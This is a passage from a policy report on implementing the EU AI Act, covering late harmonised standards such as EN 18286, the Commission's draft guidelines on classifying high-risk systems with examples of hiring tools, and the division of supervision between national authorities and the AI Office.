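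That defence is stronger for the drafting group than for the skipped vote. Where CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, they will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Suppose a researcher points out during the enquiry that a test for bias misses a common form of discrimination. Even if the experts agreed, the flawed test could still appear in the published standard. The Commission's own assessment would then be the last chance to catch the problem. If the Commission missed it and cited the standard, firms could rely on that standard until a new version arrived.

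### The first standard

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first draft to go through the procedure. The working group agreed on its text unanimously on 14 October 2025. The public enquiry opened on 30 October, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki, and closed on 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates the citation to 14 October 2026.

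| Step for EN 18286 | Date | Days since the first request |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 22 May 2023 | 0 |
| Working group agrees on the draft | 14 October 2025 | 876 |
| Public enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 892 |
| Public enquiry closes | 22 January 2026 | 976 |
| Adoption | 12 July 2026 | 1,147 |
| Citation in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 | 1,241 |

The whole process took three years, four months and 22 days. Reaching an agreed draft took about 70% of that time, and the remaining steps took exactly a year. Between July and October 2026, a firm that followed the finished standard would have gained no presumption of conformity from it.

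EN 18286 gives providers a framework for governing their AI work, controlling a system through its life cycle and keeping documentation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. It supports Article 17 of the Act and applies to any sector. The maker of a hiring tool can use it to decide who signs off a new version and what records to keep. Other standards cover how representative the tool's training data must be and how to measure its accuracy.

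Under the new date for Annex III systems, providers will have the cited standard for about thirteen and a half months before their duties begin, close to the fifteen months originally planned. Without the postponement, which the legislators justified partly by the missing standards, the duties would have started before the standard was cited.

### The nine remaining areas

The unfinished standards cover most of what the Act requires of the system itself. The table shows what JTC 21 was writing for each area and how far it had got in November 2025, according to ETUC. The Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, matches most of the drafts to the Act's requirements. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

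| Requested area | Main drafts | Stage in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Working group resolving the remaining requests for changes |
| Data governance and quality | prEN 18284 on data sets, prEN 18283 on bias | Working drafts expected in December |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | In drafting, with a newly approved scope |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In drafting, with a newly approved scope |
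| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity specification for AI systems | With the Commission for a preview before public enquiry |
| Conformity assessment | Conformity assessment framework | In development, according to the secretariat's September slides |

Several other documents were to support these standards, including one on computer vision and an international standard on logging, whose three-month ballot was about to open. During the enquiry on EN 18286, the standards bodies expected the standard on risk management to follow soon, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. That standard and the rest were still unfinished in October 2026.

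The standards on data sets and bias were among the furthest behind, and seven months after the original deadline they had not reached the working-draft stage. The maker of a hiring tool needs these standards more than the others, because records of past hiring may be biased.

JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 in development by September 2026, according to a fact sheet from the Portail Qualité. One of the published standards sets out the competence that professional AI ethicists need, although the Act does not require anyone to have it. The boards' hold on new projects did not affect that standard because it was already out for public enquiry.

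EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to its citation, which is a rough guide for the remaining standards. At the same pace, another draft would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, when the Annex III duties are now due to start. Even then, firms would have no time to prepare. Later standards may move faster now that the Commission and JTC 21 have been through the procedure once, but these standards also deal with harder subjects.

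### Why the work took so long

The Commission requested the standards in 2023, before the Act's text was final, and acknowledged in 2025 that its requirements had to reflect the final text. The early request probably caused some of the delay, but it cannot explain most of it. The new request covered the same ten areas as the old one, and the experts had been able to start more than a year before the legislators finished the Act.

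The novelty of the subject is a better explanation, and the people involved largely agree. The Commission called the matters technically complex and novel when it set the second deadline. The JTC 21 secretariat described the standards as the first of their kind. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, argues that the regulator wanted standards in areas with no state of the art.

Conventional product standards deal with physical hazards, such as electric shocks from appliances, and engineers have long experience of testing for these. The Commission's request also covers risks to fundamental rights, and it required CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in that field. No equally settled test exists for whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

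International standards helped less than they might have. ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, had published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in 2023. The Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed too much from the Act's. Such management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 had also turned down joint development with ISO and IEC for two key standards. JTC 21 therefore had to write more of the material itself, although some supporting documents are still international projects.

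The secretariat and Smith also partly attribute the delay to the committee, JTC 21. Its participants come from more than 20 countries, and many of its experts were new to drafting standards. Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and adds that the standards organisations had limited resources and a tight schedule from the start.

The order in which the drafts matured helps separate these explanations. The same committee produced them all, under the same rules and with the same late change in the law. The draft on quality management, where firms and standards bodies have decades of experience, advanced first and with unanimous agreement. The drafts on bias and data quality, where methods are least settled, were far behind. Different working groups wrote them, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the subject mattered more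 than the size of the committee.

### Who writes the standards

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman. It argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards and that the Commission had failed to make the process open and accountable. Because the EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, the group wanted the public to know who the experts work for, which clients the consultants among them represent, and what the committee's minutes and working documents contain.

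Outsiders can find out very little of this. CEN and CENELEC's rules limit working documents to participating bodies, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not hold this information either. The platform that JTC 21 uses shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The Commission had some evidence against the charge of industry dominance. In a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, as the complaint pointed out. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence when some members can afford to attend every meeting and others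 cannot.

The Commission also argued that industry needs a central role, because firms have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 had to follow the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, companies that provide AI systems could not take part. That is a fair objection to copying those rules in full, but it does not justify keeping participants' employers secret.

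The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it has been cited. Until then, it said, publishing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. The standards bodies replied that they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website and a newsletter that has about 500 subscribers.

Groups outside industry take part in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms and receives EU funding, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, but in slides for a CEN-CENELEC event (2026) it complained that only professional standardisers can afford to take part and that its formal right to give an opinion has little force. The 34 national bodies hold the votes, and ETUC does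 not have an expert in each of them. Its EU operating grants average €366,000 a year for standards work in all fields, not just AI.

Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, pressed the Commission further in an April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the Court had required disclosure of finished standards but had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In her decision, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has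 to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

Openness and speed conflict here. Giving more participants a real say would probably have slowed consensus, and the fast track saves time partly by reducing what later comments can change. But publishing the names of the experts' employers would hardly delay a draft.

### The unused fallback

Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if CEN and CENELEC decline a request for standards, miss the deadline, or produce standards that depart from the request or don't address fundamental rights well enough. The Commission must also conclude that it cannot expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period.

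A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited standard. Common specifications are more binding than a standard, however, because a provider that chooses another method must justify that it meets the Act's requirements to at least an equivalent level.

CEN and CENELEC have been past their deadline since 31 August 2025, so the Commission has had grounds to consider common specifications. In February 2026 it said it was not planning to do so. It preferred to support JTC 21, whose standards would reflect a consensus of industry and society, and suggested that it could fill gaps with guidance. It would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment.

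The choice is understandable. Commission officials would have had the same shortage of settled methods as JTC 21 and fewer specialists, and a rival text might have led some experts to stop working on the standards. But it also meant the fallback did not help firms during the delay it was designed for.

### Complying without a standard

A provider must comply with the Act even where no standard exists. The maker of the hiring tool can follow EN 18286 for its quality management, but it has to devise and justify its own methods for everything else.

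A firm can start preparing from the draft standards that national standards bodies release for comment during a public enquiry, which show the direction the experts are taking. JTC 21 published a technical report on data governance and quality in 2024. It is also preparing an overview of how the standards fit together and what kinds of requirement to expect, partly to soften the effect of the delays. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse many of its procedures, although the certificate does not establish compliance with Article 17. None of these documents gives a presumption of conformity. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states this explicitly for the planned overview.

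A large company can afford to redo its compliance case if the final standard differs from what it expected, but a small one may reasonably wait for the standard and then have too little time. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges in recital 2 that the late standards contributed to a heavier burden than the legislators had expected.

For some biometric systems, a missing standard also changes who checks conformity. The provider of a hiring tool checks its own conformity whether or not standards exist. Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may generally do the same only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Where neither exists, a notified body must assess the system. Similarly, Smith notes that nearly all makers of radio equipment had to plan for an expensive outside assessment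 until the Commission cited standards for certain cybersecurity duties in 2025.

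## Guidance on which systems count as high-risk

A firm needs these standards only if it is making a high-risk system, and Article 6 of the AI Act contains the test for that. Article 6 also required the Commission to publish guidelines on the test, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, but they are the fullest official account of how the test works.

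### The test step by step

A provider can work through Article 6 in this order:

1. It checks that its software is an AI system, meaning that the software infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations.
2. It checks the product route. The system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.
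3. It compares the system's intended purpose with the uses in Annex III. The list has 25 entries, and a system whose purpose is not on it cannot be high-risk by this route.
4. If the purpose is on the list, the provider asks whether the system profiles people. A listed system that does so is always high-risk.
5. If there is no profiling, the provider looks at the four exceptions in Article 6(3). One is enough to take the system out of the high-risk class.

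The exceptions apply only to the listed uses, not to the product route. They rest on the idea that some systems used in a sensitive area have no material influence on the decisions made there. The European Commission illustrates them with examples like these:

| Exception | What may qualify | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring applications, or labelling documents "useful" and "less useful" |
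| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished text | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

The Commission reads all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Requiring a person to review the output does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

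Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. A hiring system might profile recruiters as well as applicants. Suppose a company uses AI to find recruiters whose decisions depart from its usual pattern. The exception for detecting patterns applies if the system works on anonymised records of past hiring, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and is high-risk.

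### A tool that ranks applicants

The hiring tool from the earlier sections falls under Annex III, which covers recruitment, and is unrelated to the products in Annex I. The tool uses personal data to judge how well each applicant would do the job. This is profiling, so the exceptions don't apply and the tool is high-risk.

The exemptions for narrow procedural tasks and for preparing someone else's assessment would not have applied anyway, because a score is an evaluation of an individual case.

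The tool can be high-risk even though recruiters make the final decision and can overrule the ranking. In its draft, the European Commission classes an almost identical tool as high-risk, although recruiters keep their discretion there too. It does so because the scores are a primary input to the decision and could lower the ranking of candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities. A system need only have an appreciable influence on the decision to count as evaluating candidates.

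### A tool that converts CVs

Another firm sells a tool that copies the contents of CVs in any layout into a common format. The tool processes personal data but does not evaluate applicants, so it does not profile them. In the Commission's view, a system that converts file formats, or sorts degrees into standard categories without weighting them, may qualify as preparatory. If the converter qualifies, it is not high-risk, and its provider needs no quality management system, conformity assessment or CE marking.

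The provider still has two duties. Before putting the tool on the market, it must document its assessment, which should contain:

- the tool's intended purpose;
- why that purpose falls under Annex III;
- which exception applies, and why;
- why the tool does not profile people.

The provider must give this document to a market surveillance authority on request. It must also register the tool in the EU database. The Commission encourages employers to check there that the provider has claimed the exception. The EU's 2026 amending law kept the registration requirement but removed two entries from the required information to reduce costs. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties, it can penalize the provider and order it to comply.

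The Commission also suggests that software which only displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the listed use altogether. The maker of a converter could reasonably argue either that its tool is outside the list or that it is on the list but benefits from an exception. Only in the second case would the tool need to be registered.

The Commission's own classification is also inconsistent. In one example, it describes a tool that organises information from CVs in a searchable database as performing a narrow procedural task, but cites the exception for preparatory tasks. The result is the same, because a narrow task that comes before the assessment can meet both conditions. However, a provider has to name its exception in the file and would be wise to name both.

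Adding a "match score" to the converter would make it high-risk. So would selling it as a module of the ranking tool, because the Commission assesses connected components as one system if together they influence an individual decision. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

A CV converter sold separately keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence individual cases. An employer may well pass the converted CVs to another company's ranking tool, and the draft does not make clear whether the converter's maker would then lose the exemption, or how it would know that this had happened. The exemption also depends on the tool's task rather than its quality, so a badly made converter could be exempt even if it misreads a foreign diploma, in which case a recruiter searching the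 database may never find the applicant.

### General tools and the provider's stated purpose

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. This definition works well for a product sold only to recruiters but less well for an office assistant that can both summarise reports and compare job applicants.

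The European Commission proposes to treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Prohibiting use for hiring in the terms of service would not help a provider that advertises the tool to recruiters.

On this reading, the maker of an ordinary chatbot could become subject to the full high-risk duties because it did not rule out use in recruitment. The rule prevents providers from avoiding those duties by selling a hiring tool under a vaguer name. But a court might not accept that a provider intends a use simply because it doesn't exclude it, since the Act ties purpose to what the provider specifies and has a separate category for foreseeable misuse.

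Providers of general tools now have a second reason to exclude high-risk uses. If a firm turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The 2026 law spells out these duties, which do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such an exclusion and uses a chatbot to rank applicants must meet the duties of a high-risk system's provider without the chatbot maker's help.

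### A new definition of "safety component"

The legislators changed part of the high-risk test for AI in regulated products while the Commission was still explaining it. Whether such a system is high-risk often depends on whether it is a safety component. The 2024 definition covered components that fulfil a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, but it did not define "safety function". According to recital 7 of the EU's amending law, the legislators concluded that this left providers uncertain and risked making too many systems high-risk.

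They made three changes:

- A component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component.
- A product does not meet the condition of outside assessment if it needs that assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference that does not affect health and safety.

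Even under the second change, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. In a lift, for example, AI software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, while software that sends lifts to busy floors to reduce waiting times is one only if a malfunction could put passengers in danger. The manufacturer therefore still has to analyse how the software might fail before relying on the narrower definition, though the change should spare it some argument about plainly harmless features.

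The legislators also clarified that a high-risk classification does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product using harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so as long as it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Only one AI standard had been cited by October 2026, so no manufacturer could yet meet that condition.

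The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, the day after the consultation on the draft guidelines closed, and entered into force on 27 July. A manufacturer that had classified its products in June under the old definition had to check them again. Manufacturers had warning of the change, because the Parliament and the Council had reached a provisional agreement on the law before the Commission released the draft guidelines, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted.

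### From the missed deadline to the final text

The draft came out 106 days after the deadline and 75 days before the duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start. Firms had waited for it through several delays, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission had already consulted stakeholders once and taken input from the member states through the AI Board.

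The negotiations on the amending law may explain part of the delay. The draft guidelines already include the postponed dates for the high-risk duties, which the Commission could not have given confidently in February. By waiting for the political agreement, the Commission avoided publishing a text that it would soon have had to correct, but it also left firms without official examples while they still had to plan for August 2026. The legislators later postponed the rest of Article 6 but not paragraph 5, which requires the Commission to issue the guidelines.

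The European Commission opened the consultation on the day it published the draft guidelines and planned to close it on 23 June. It extended the deadline to 23 July and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance software company Secure Privacy. The Commission does not appear to have adopted them by early December.

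If the Commission keeps to that date, providers of Annex III systems will have the final guidelines at least 336 days before their duties begin, compared with 181 days under the original timetable. They will have longer to prepare, even though the Commission missed its deadline, because their duties were postponed. Until the final guidelines are published, firms can work from the draft. Secure Privacy expects national authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that disagrees with it should document its reasons.

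### Why uses are harder to classify than models

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems have no starting point comparable to the compute figure in its guidelines on general-purpose models. Their chapter on Annex III is about 147 pages long, and the Commission gives twenty practical examples for recruitment and selection alone.

Much of this length comes from covering many sectors, each with its own law. The European Commission draws on EU employment directives and court cases to explain when AI affects the terms of somebody's employment. It concludes that refusing a request for leave can qualify, while moving a lunch break within a shift does not. For law enforcement, it has to explain who acts on behalf of the police. An accounting firm that looks for money laundering because the law requires it to acts on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk under the law enforcement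 heading.

Classification can also depend on who uses a system and what for, which a provider cannot determine by examining its code. A tool that recommends vacancies to a jobseeker who runs it independently falls outside the recruitment heading, but a similar tool is high-risk if it makes recommendations for an employment agency's caseworkers. Software that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of required skills is exempt, but software that devises the requirements itself is not.

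Some of the Commission's explanations raise new questions, such as how to treat credit scoring of sole traders. The Commission describes sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity, which would make scoring their credit high-risk. But in the example that follows, it says that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. For somebody who works alone, business and personal income may be the same money.

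Hogan Lovells expects the high-risk rules to affect far more organisations than the rules on general-purpose models. The guidelines therefore have to be usable by many firms that have never dealt with the AI Office, including small software companies and employers that adapt a tool for their own use.

Computation is itself a rough proxy for risk, and these difficulties do not make it the better test. The ranking tool and the CV converter could both run on the same language model, and so have the same training computation, but only the ranking tool influences who gets an interview. A test based on use captures that difference, and it is harder to apply partly because it depends on circumstances that a compute figure leaves out.

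Some uses are easy to classify. Software that only schedules interviews is exempt, while software that scores applicants' answers is high-risk. Uses that fall between these are harder to classify, and the Commission plans to collect more examples from providers, deployers and the member states. The examples should help with common products, but a firm with an unusual product will still have to reason by analogy.

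### Guidance still to come

Knowing that a system is high-risk is only the start, and the Commission still has to finish several documents that explain what follows from it:

| Guidance | Date or status |
|---|---|
| Final guidelines on classification | Promised by the end of 2026 |
| How the AI Act fits with product law for Annex I systems | Due by 1 August 2027 |
| Post-market monitoring plan, with a template | Due by 2 September 2027 |
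| Template for fundamental rights impact assessments | No date in the law; draft open for feedback in November 2026 |
| Responsibilities along the supply chain under Article 25 | In preparation |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Draft published, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank |

The guidance on product law is meant to show manufacturers how to build the AI Act's risk and quality management into their existing procedures. It is due a year before the duties for Annex I systems begin. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also adopt delegated acts identifying where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers do not face overlapping requirements.

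Providers of Annex III systems will have less time with the guidance on post-market monitoring, which means tracking a system's performance after sale. The monitoring plan is part of a system's technical documentation, but the guidance is due only 91 days before the providers' duties start. The legislators removed the Commission's power to impose a single template and asked for a voluntary one instead. A provider can therefore write its own plan now, but may have to revise it in the autumn of 2027.

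The impact assessment template is for deployers, such as a public employer that uses the hiring tool. It is a questionnaire, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The 2026 law will let deployers reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment they have already made under data protection law.

Small firms are also waiting for a simplified form for technical documentation and for guidelines on simpler quality management. The EU's amending law requires the Commission to produce both but sets no deadline. Its recitals say only that measures to support compliance should be ready "in due time".

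## The supervisors: one EU office and 27 national systems

A provider that disagrees with the Commission about whether its system is high-risk will usually have to argue the point with a national authority. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint these authorities. As of 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had appointed all the required authorities, according to a survey by the Future of Life Institute.

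Providers of general-purpose models have had one clear supervisor throughout, the Commission. Article 88 of the Act gives it exclusive power to enforce their duties, and its AI Office was already organising the Code of Practice a year before those duties applied. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note for the European Parliament's research service, describes the overall system as a hybrid, with central supervision for models and mostly national supervision for systems.

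### What each member state had to appoint

Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority. A market surveillance authority checks systems that are already on the market. It can demand documents, data sets and, in some circumstances, source code. It can also order corrections and impose penalties. If a country has several market surveillance authorities, one must act as the single point of contact for the Commission, other governments and the public.

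A notifying authority vets, designates and monitors the notified bodies that examine AI systems before sale. It also informs the Commission and the other member states of each designation. Article 70 (*Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*, ai-act-law.eu) requires governments to give both kinds of authority adequate money, staff and infrastructure.

Member states also had until 2 November 2024 to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. All 27 have now done so. This task was easier because governments only had to name organisations that already had a mandate. The law firm CMS counts 208 of these bodies in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*.

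However, those bodies depend on the market surveillance authorities. Under the 2026 amending law, an equality body investigating a hiring tool must request its AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority. In a country without such an authority, the equality body has nobody to ask for them, though it keeps any powers it has under other laws.

### How many were ready

The Future of Life Institute's survey sorts the member states into three groups:

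| Position on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority appointed | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One authority, a bill or an announcement | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither appointed | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

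At most six of the nine complete countries can have met the deadline, because the laws of Italy, Slovenia and Finland took effect between October 2025 and January 2026. Germany also missed it. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, complained that companies now had no binding contact for questions about the Act (Çelebi, 2025). The German cabinet adopted a draft law in February 2026, but in June both chambers of parliament still had to pass it.

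The Commission's official list covers only single points of contact, and Marcelin counted eight on it in March 2026. Three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) were still waiting for a final national decision, according to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page. The list understated progress because it left out Finland, whose law had been in force since January.

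*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) also found authorities in national law that were missing from the Commission's lists. By September 2026 this database held 72 bodies in 30 countries (the EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), including 41 market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities. It classes Austria and Belgium as having a central AI supervisor, although neither had formally appointed one by June. The totals therefore probably include some bodies that were still waiting for a legal mandate.

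CMS counts about 2,000 market surveillance authorities and concludes that member states met their obligation to notify them. That count includes the bodies that already enforce EU product law, such as Greece's recycling agency. Many of these will supervise AI in the products they know, but a government can have such bodies without having decided who will supervise hiring tools. Greece had appointed neither kind of authority under the AI Act by June 2026.

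### Ireland, Austria and Denmark

Ireland gave the work to existing organisations, making 15 of them market surveillance authorities and appointing four notifying authorities, including its medicines regulator. According to Kroet, the government announced in September 2025 that Ireland was among the few member states fully ready to enforce the Act. The enterprise minister was to be the single point of contact until a new National AI Office took over, which the government planned for August 2026. Ireland could move early because it did not have to build an agency first, but 15 authorities need more coordination than one. In Cyprus, by contrast, the Commissioner of Communications holds all the roles.

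In 2023, an Austrian government package indicated that an AI service desk at the broadcasting and telecoms regulator would eventually become a market surveillance authority. Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), complained on 30 July that the government had still not appointed an authority, after a year of arguments over which body should be responsible. The Greens are in opposition and have reason to be harsh, but the Future of Life Institute had found the same gap six weeks earlier.

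Denmark shows that even the count of nine is generous. A Danish law in force since 2 August 2025 appointed the Agency for Digital Government and two other bodies as supervisors. A year later, the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes, had just begun to apply, but the ministry for digital affairs was still working out who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill on supervision had lapsed because of the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs the Data Ethics Council, objected that anyone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

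The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a member state that fails to appoint a market surveillance authority. That may push the government to appoint one, but firms there have no national supervisor in the meantime.

### Why national supervision is so dispersed

CMS argues that a single AI regulator would be impossible because AI is becoming part of every sector. A central bank that supervises lenders has to examine the software they use to assess borrowers, and the authority that checks lifts has to examine the AI that controls their doors. Sector regulators know these uses better than a new AI agency would.

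The drawback is that firms may face different interpretations of the same rule. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool sells it throughout the EU and one national authority orders it off the market. Another member state or the Commission can object, and the Commission then decides whether the order was justified. This procedure settles individual disputes after an authority has acted. The AI Board can only advise and coordinate.

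Marcelin notes that EU data protection law has a stronger arrangement for cross-border cases because national authorities must cooperate through a "one-stop shop". Christoph points out that dividing the work among 27 national systems has still slowed enforcement of that law, and critics have accused some authorities of lacking resources and applying it inconsistently. Developers of general-purpose models do not face this problem under the AI Act, since one institution interprets and enforces their duties.

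### Where notified bodies are needed

Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need assessment by a notified body, and providers of the others assess their own systems. If product law requires an outside assessment of an Annex I product such as a medical device, the assessor must also check the product's AI against the AI Act.

An organisation normally needs a designation under the AI Act before it can do this work. In June 2026 only the nine countries with both kinds of authority could grant one, since none of the other 18 had formally appointed a notifying authority. The Act also lacked a common set of codes for the kinds of AI each body is competent to assess.

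The EU's amending law introduced 22 codes in July 2026: 11 for product laws, three for biometrics and eight for types of technology. For example, an organisation that wants to assess software that recognises emotions in video would combine the code for emotion recognition with the one for images and video.

Under an 18-month arrangement in the same law, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices, lifts and toys may assess the AI in those products without a separate designation. Their existing approval must have included a check of their independence and competence against the AI Act's criteria, and they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

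According to the law's recitals, the power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for Annex I systems begin on 2 August 2028. But Article 43 sets only the deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body may continue while its application is pending. A manufacturer preparing for August 2028 should therefore ask its usual assessor when the assessor expects to have the new designation.

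The legislators also tried to shorten the approval process. Where product law provides for it, a body can submit one application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. A body approved under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act. Unless a government decides otherwise, the authority that already approves bodies under the product law handles the joint application. This should help countries that are late in appointing a notifying authority, but it does not cover biometrics.

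### Systems that moved to the AI Office

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems. The 2024 Act assigned it systems built on a general-purpose model when the same provider developed both. The 2026 law made this authority exclusive and extended it to systems from any company in the model developer's corporate group. It also gave the office exclusive authority over AI that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

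For a hiring tool, the supervisor now depends on who made it and where it runs:

| Situation | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| An independent firm builds the tool on another company's model | National authority |
| The model's developer, or a company in its group, builds the tool | AI Office |
| The tool is part of a designated very large platform | AI Office |
| An unrelated employer uses any of these tools | National authority, for the employer's duties |

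Two tools that use the same model to rank applicants in the same way can therefore have different supervisors. For now the division matters mainly for the bans and the transparency rules, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

The corporate-group rule has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for:

- AI related to products covered by Annex I;
- AI for critical infrastructure;
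- certain systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions;
- AI for the administration of justice.

These exceptions do not apply to AI in very large platforms and search engines. ChatGPT falls under the AI Office on both grounds, because OpenAI develops both the model and the service, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

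The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems that moved to it. It can inspect business premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A national authority that suspects one of these companies of breaking the rules can send the office a reasoned request. The office then has four months to say whether it will act. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for it and must delegate the work to a notified body.

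The change may reflect a lack of confidence in the member states. In the same law, the legislators acknowledged that national authorities were late. They justified the AI Office's wider role by "coherence, clarity and effectiveness", and effectiveness is at least partly a judgement about who can do the job.

But the basic idea dates from 2024, before any government had missed the deadline. The exceptions also fit the official reason better. Legislators who simply distrusted national authorities would hardly have left them in charge of AI for the courts and critical infrastructure, or of the many high-risk systems built by independent firms. They moved to the Commission the systems whose underlying model or platform it already supervises. If two supervisors had to examine a developer's model and its chatbot separately, they would need much of the same evidence and might reach different conclusions.

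In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X over its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. A national authority examining the same tool under the AI Act would have been working in parallel with the Commission. Doubts about national capacity may have made the legislators readier to centralise supervision, but the need for coherent supervision better explains which systems they chose.

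Having the Commission enforce both laws does not guarantee coherence, though. The law's recitals let officials use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks the main remaining gap is institutional. She recommends that the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments.

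### Who does the work

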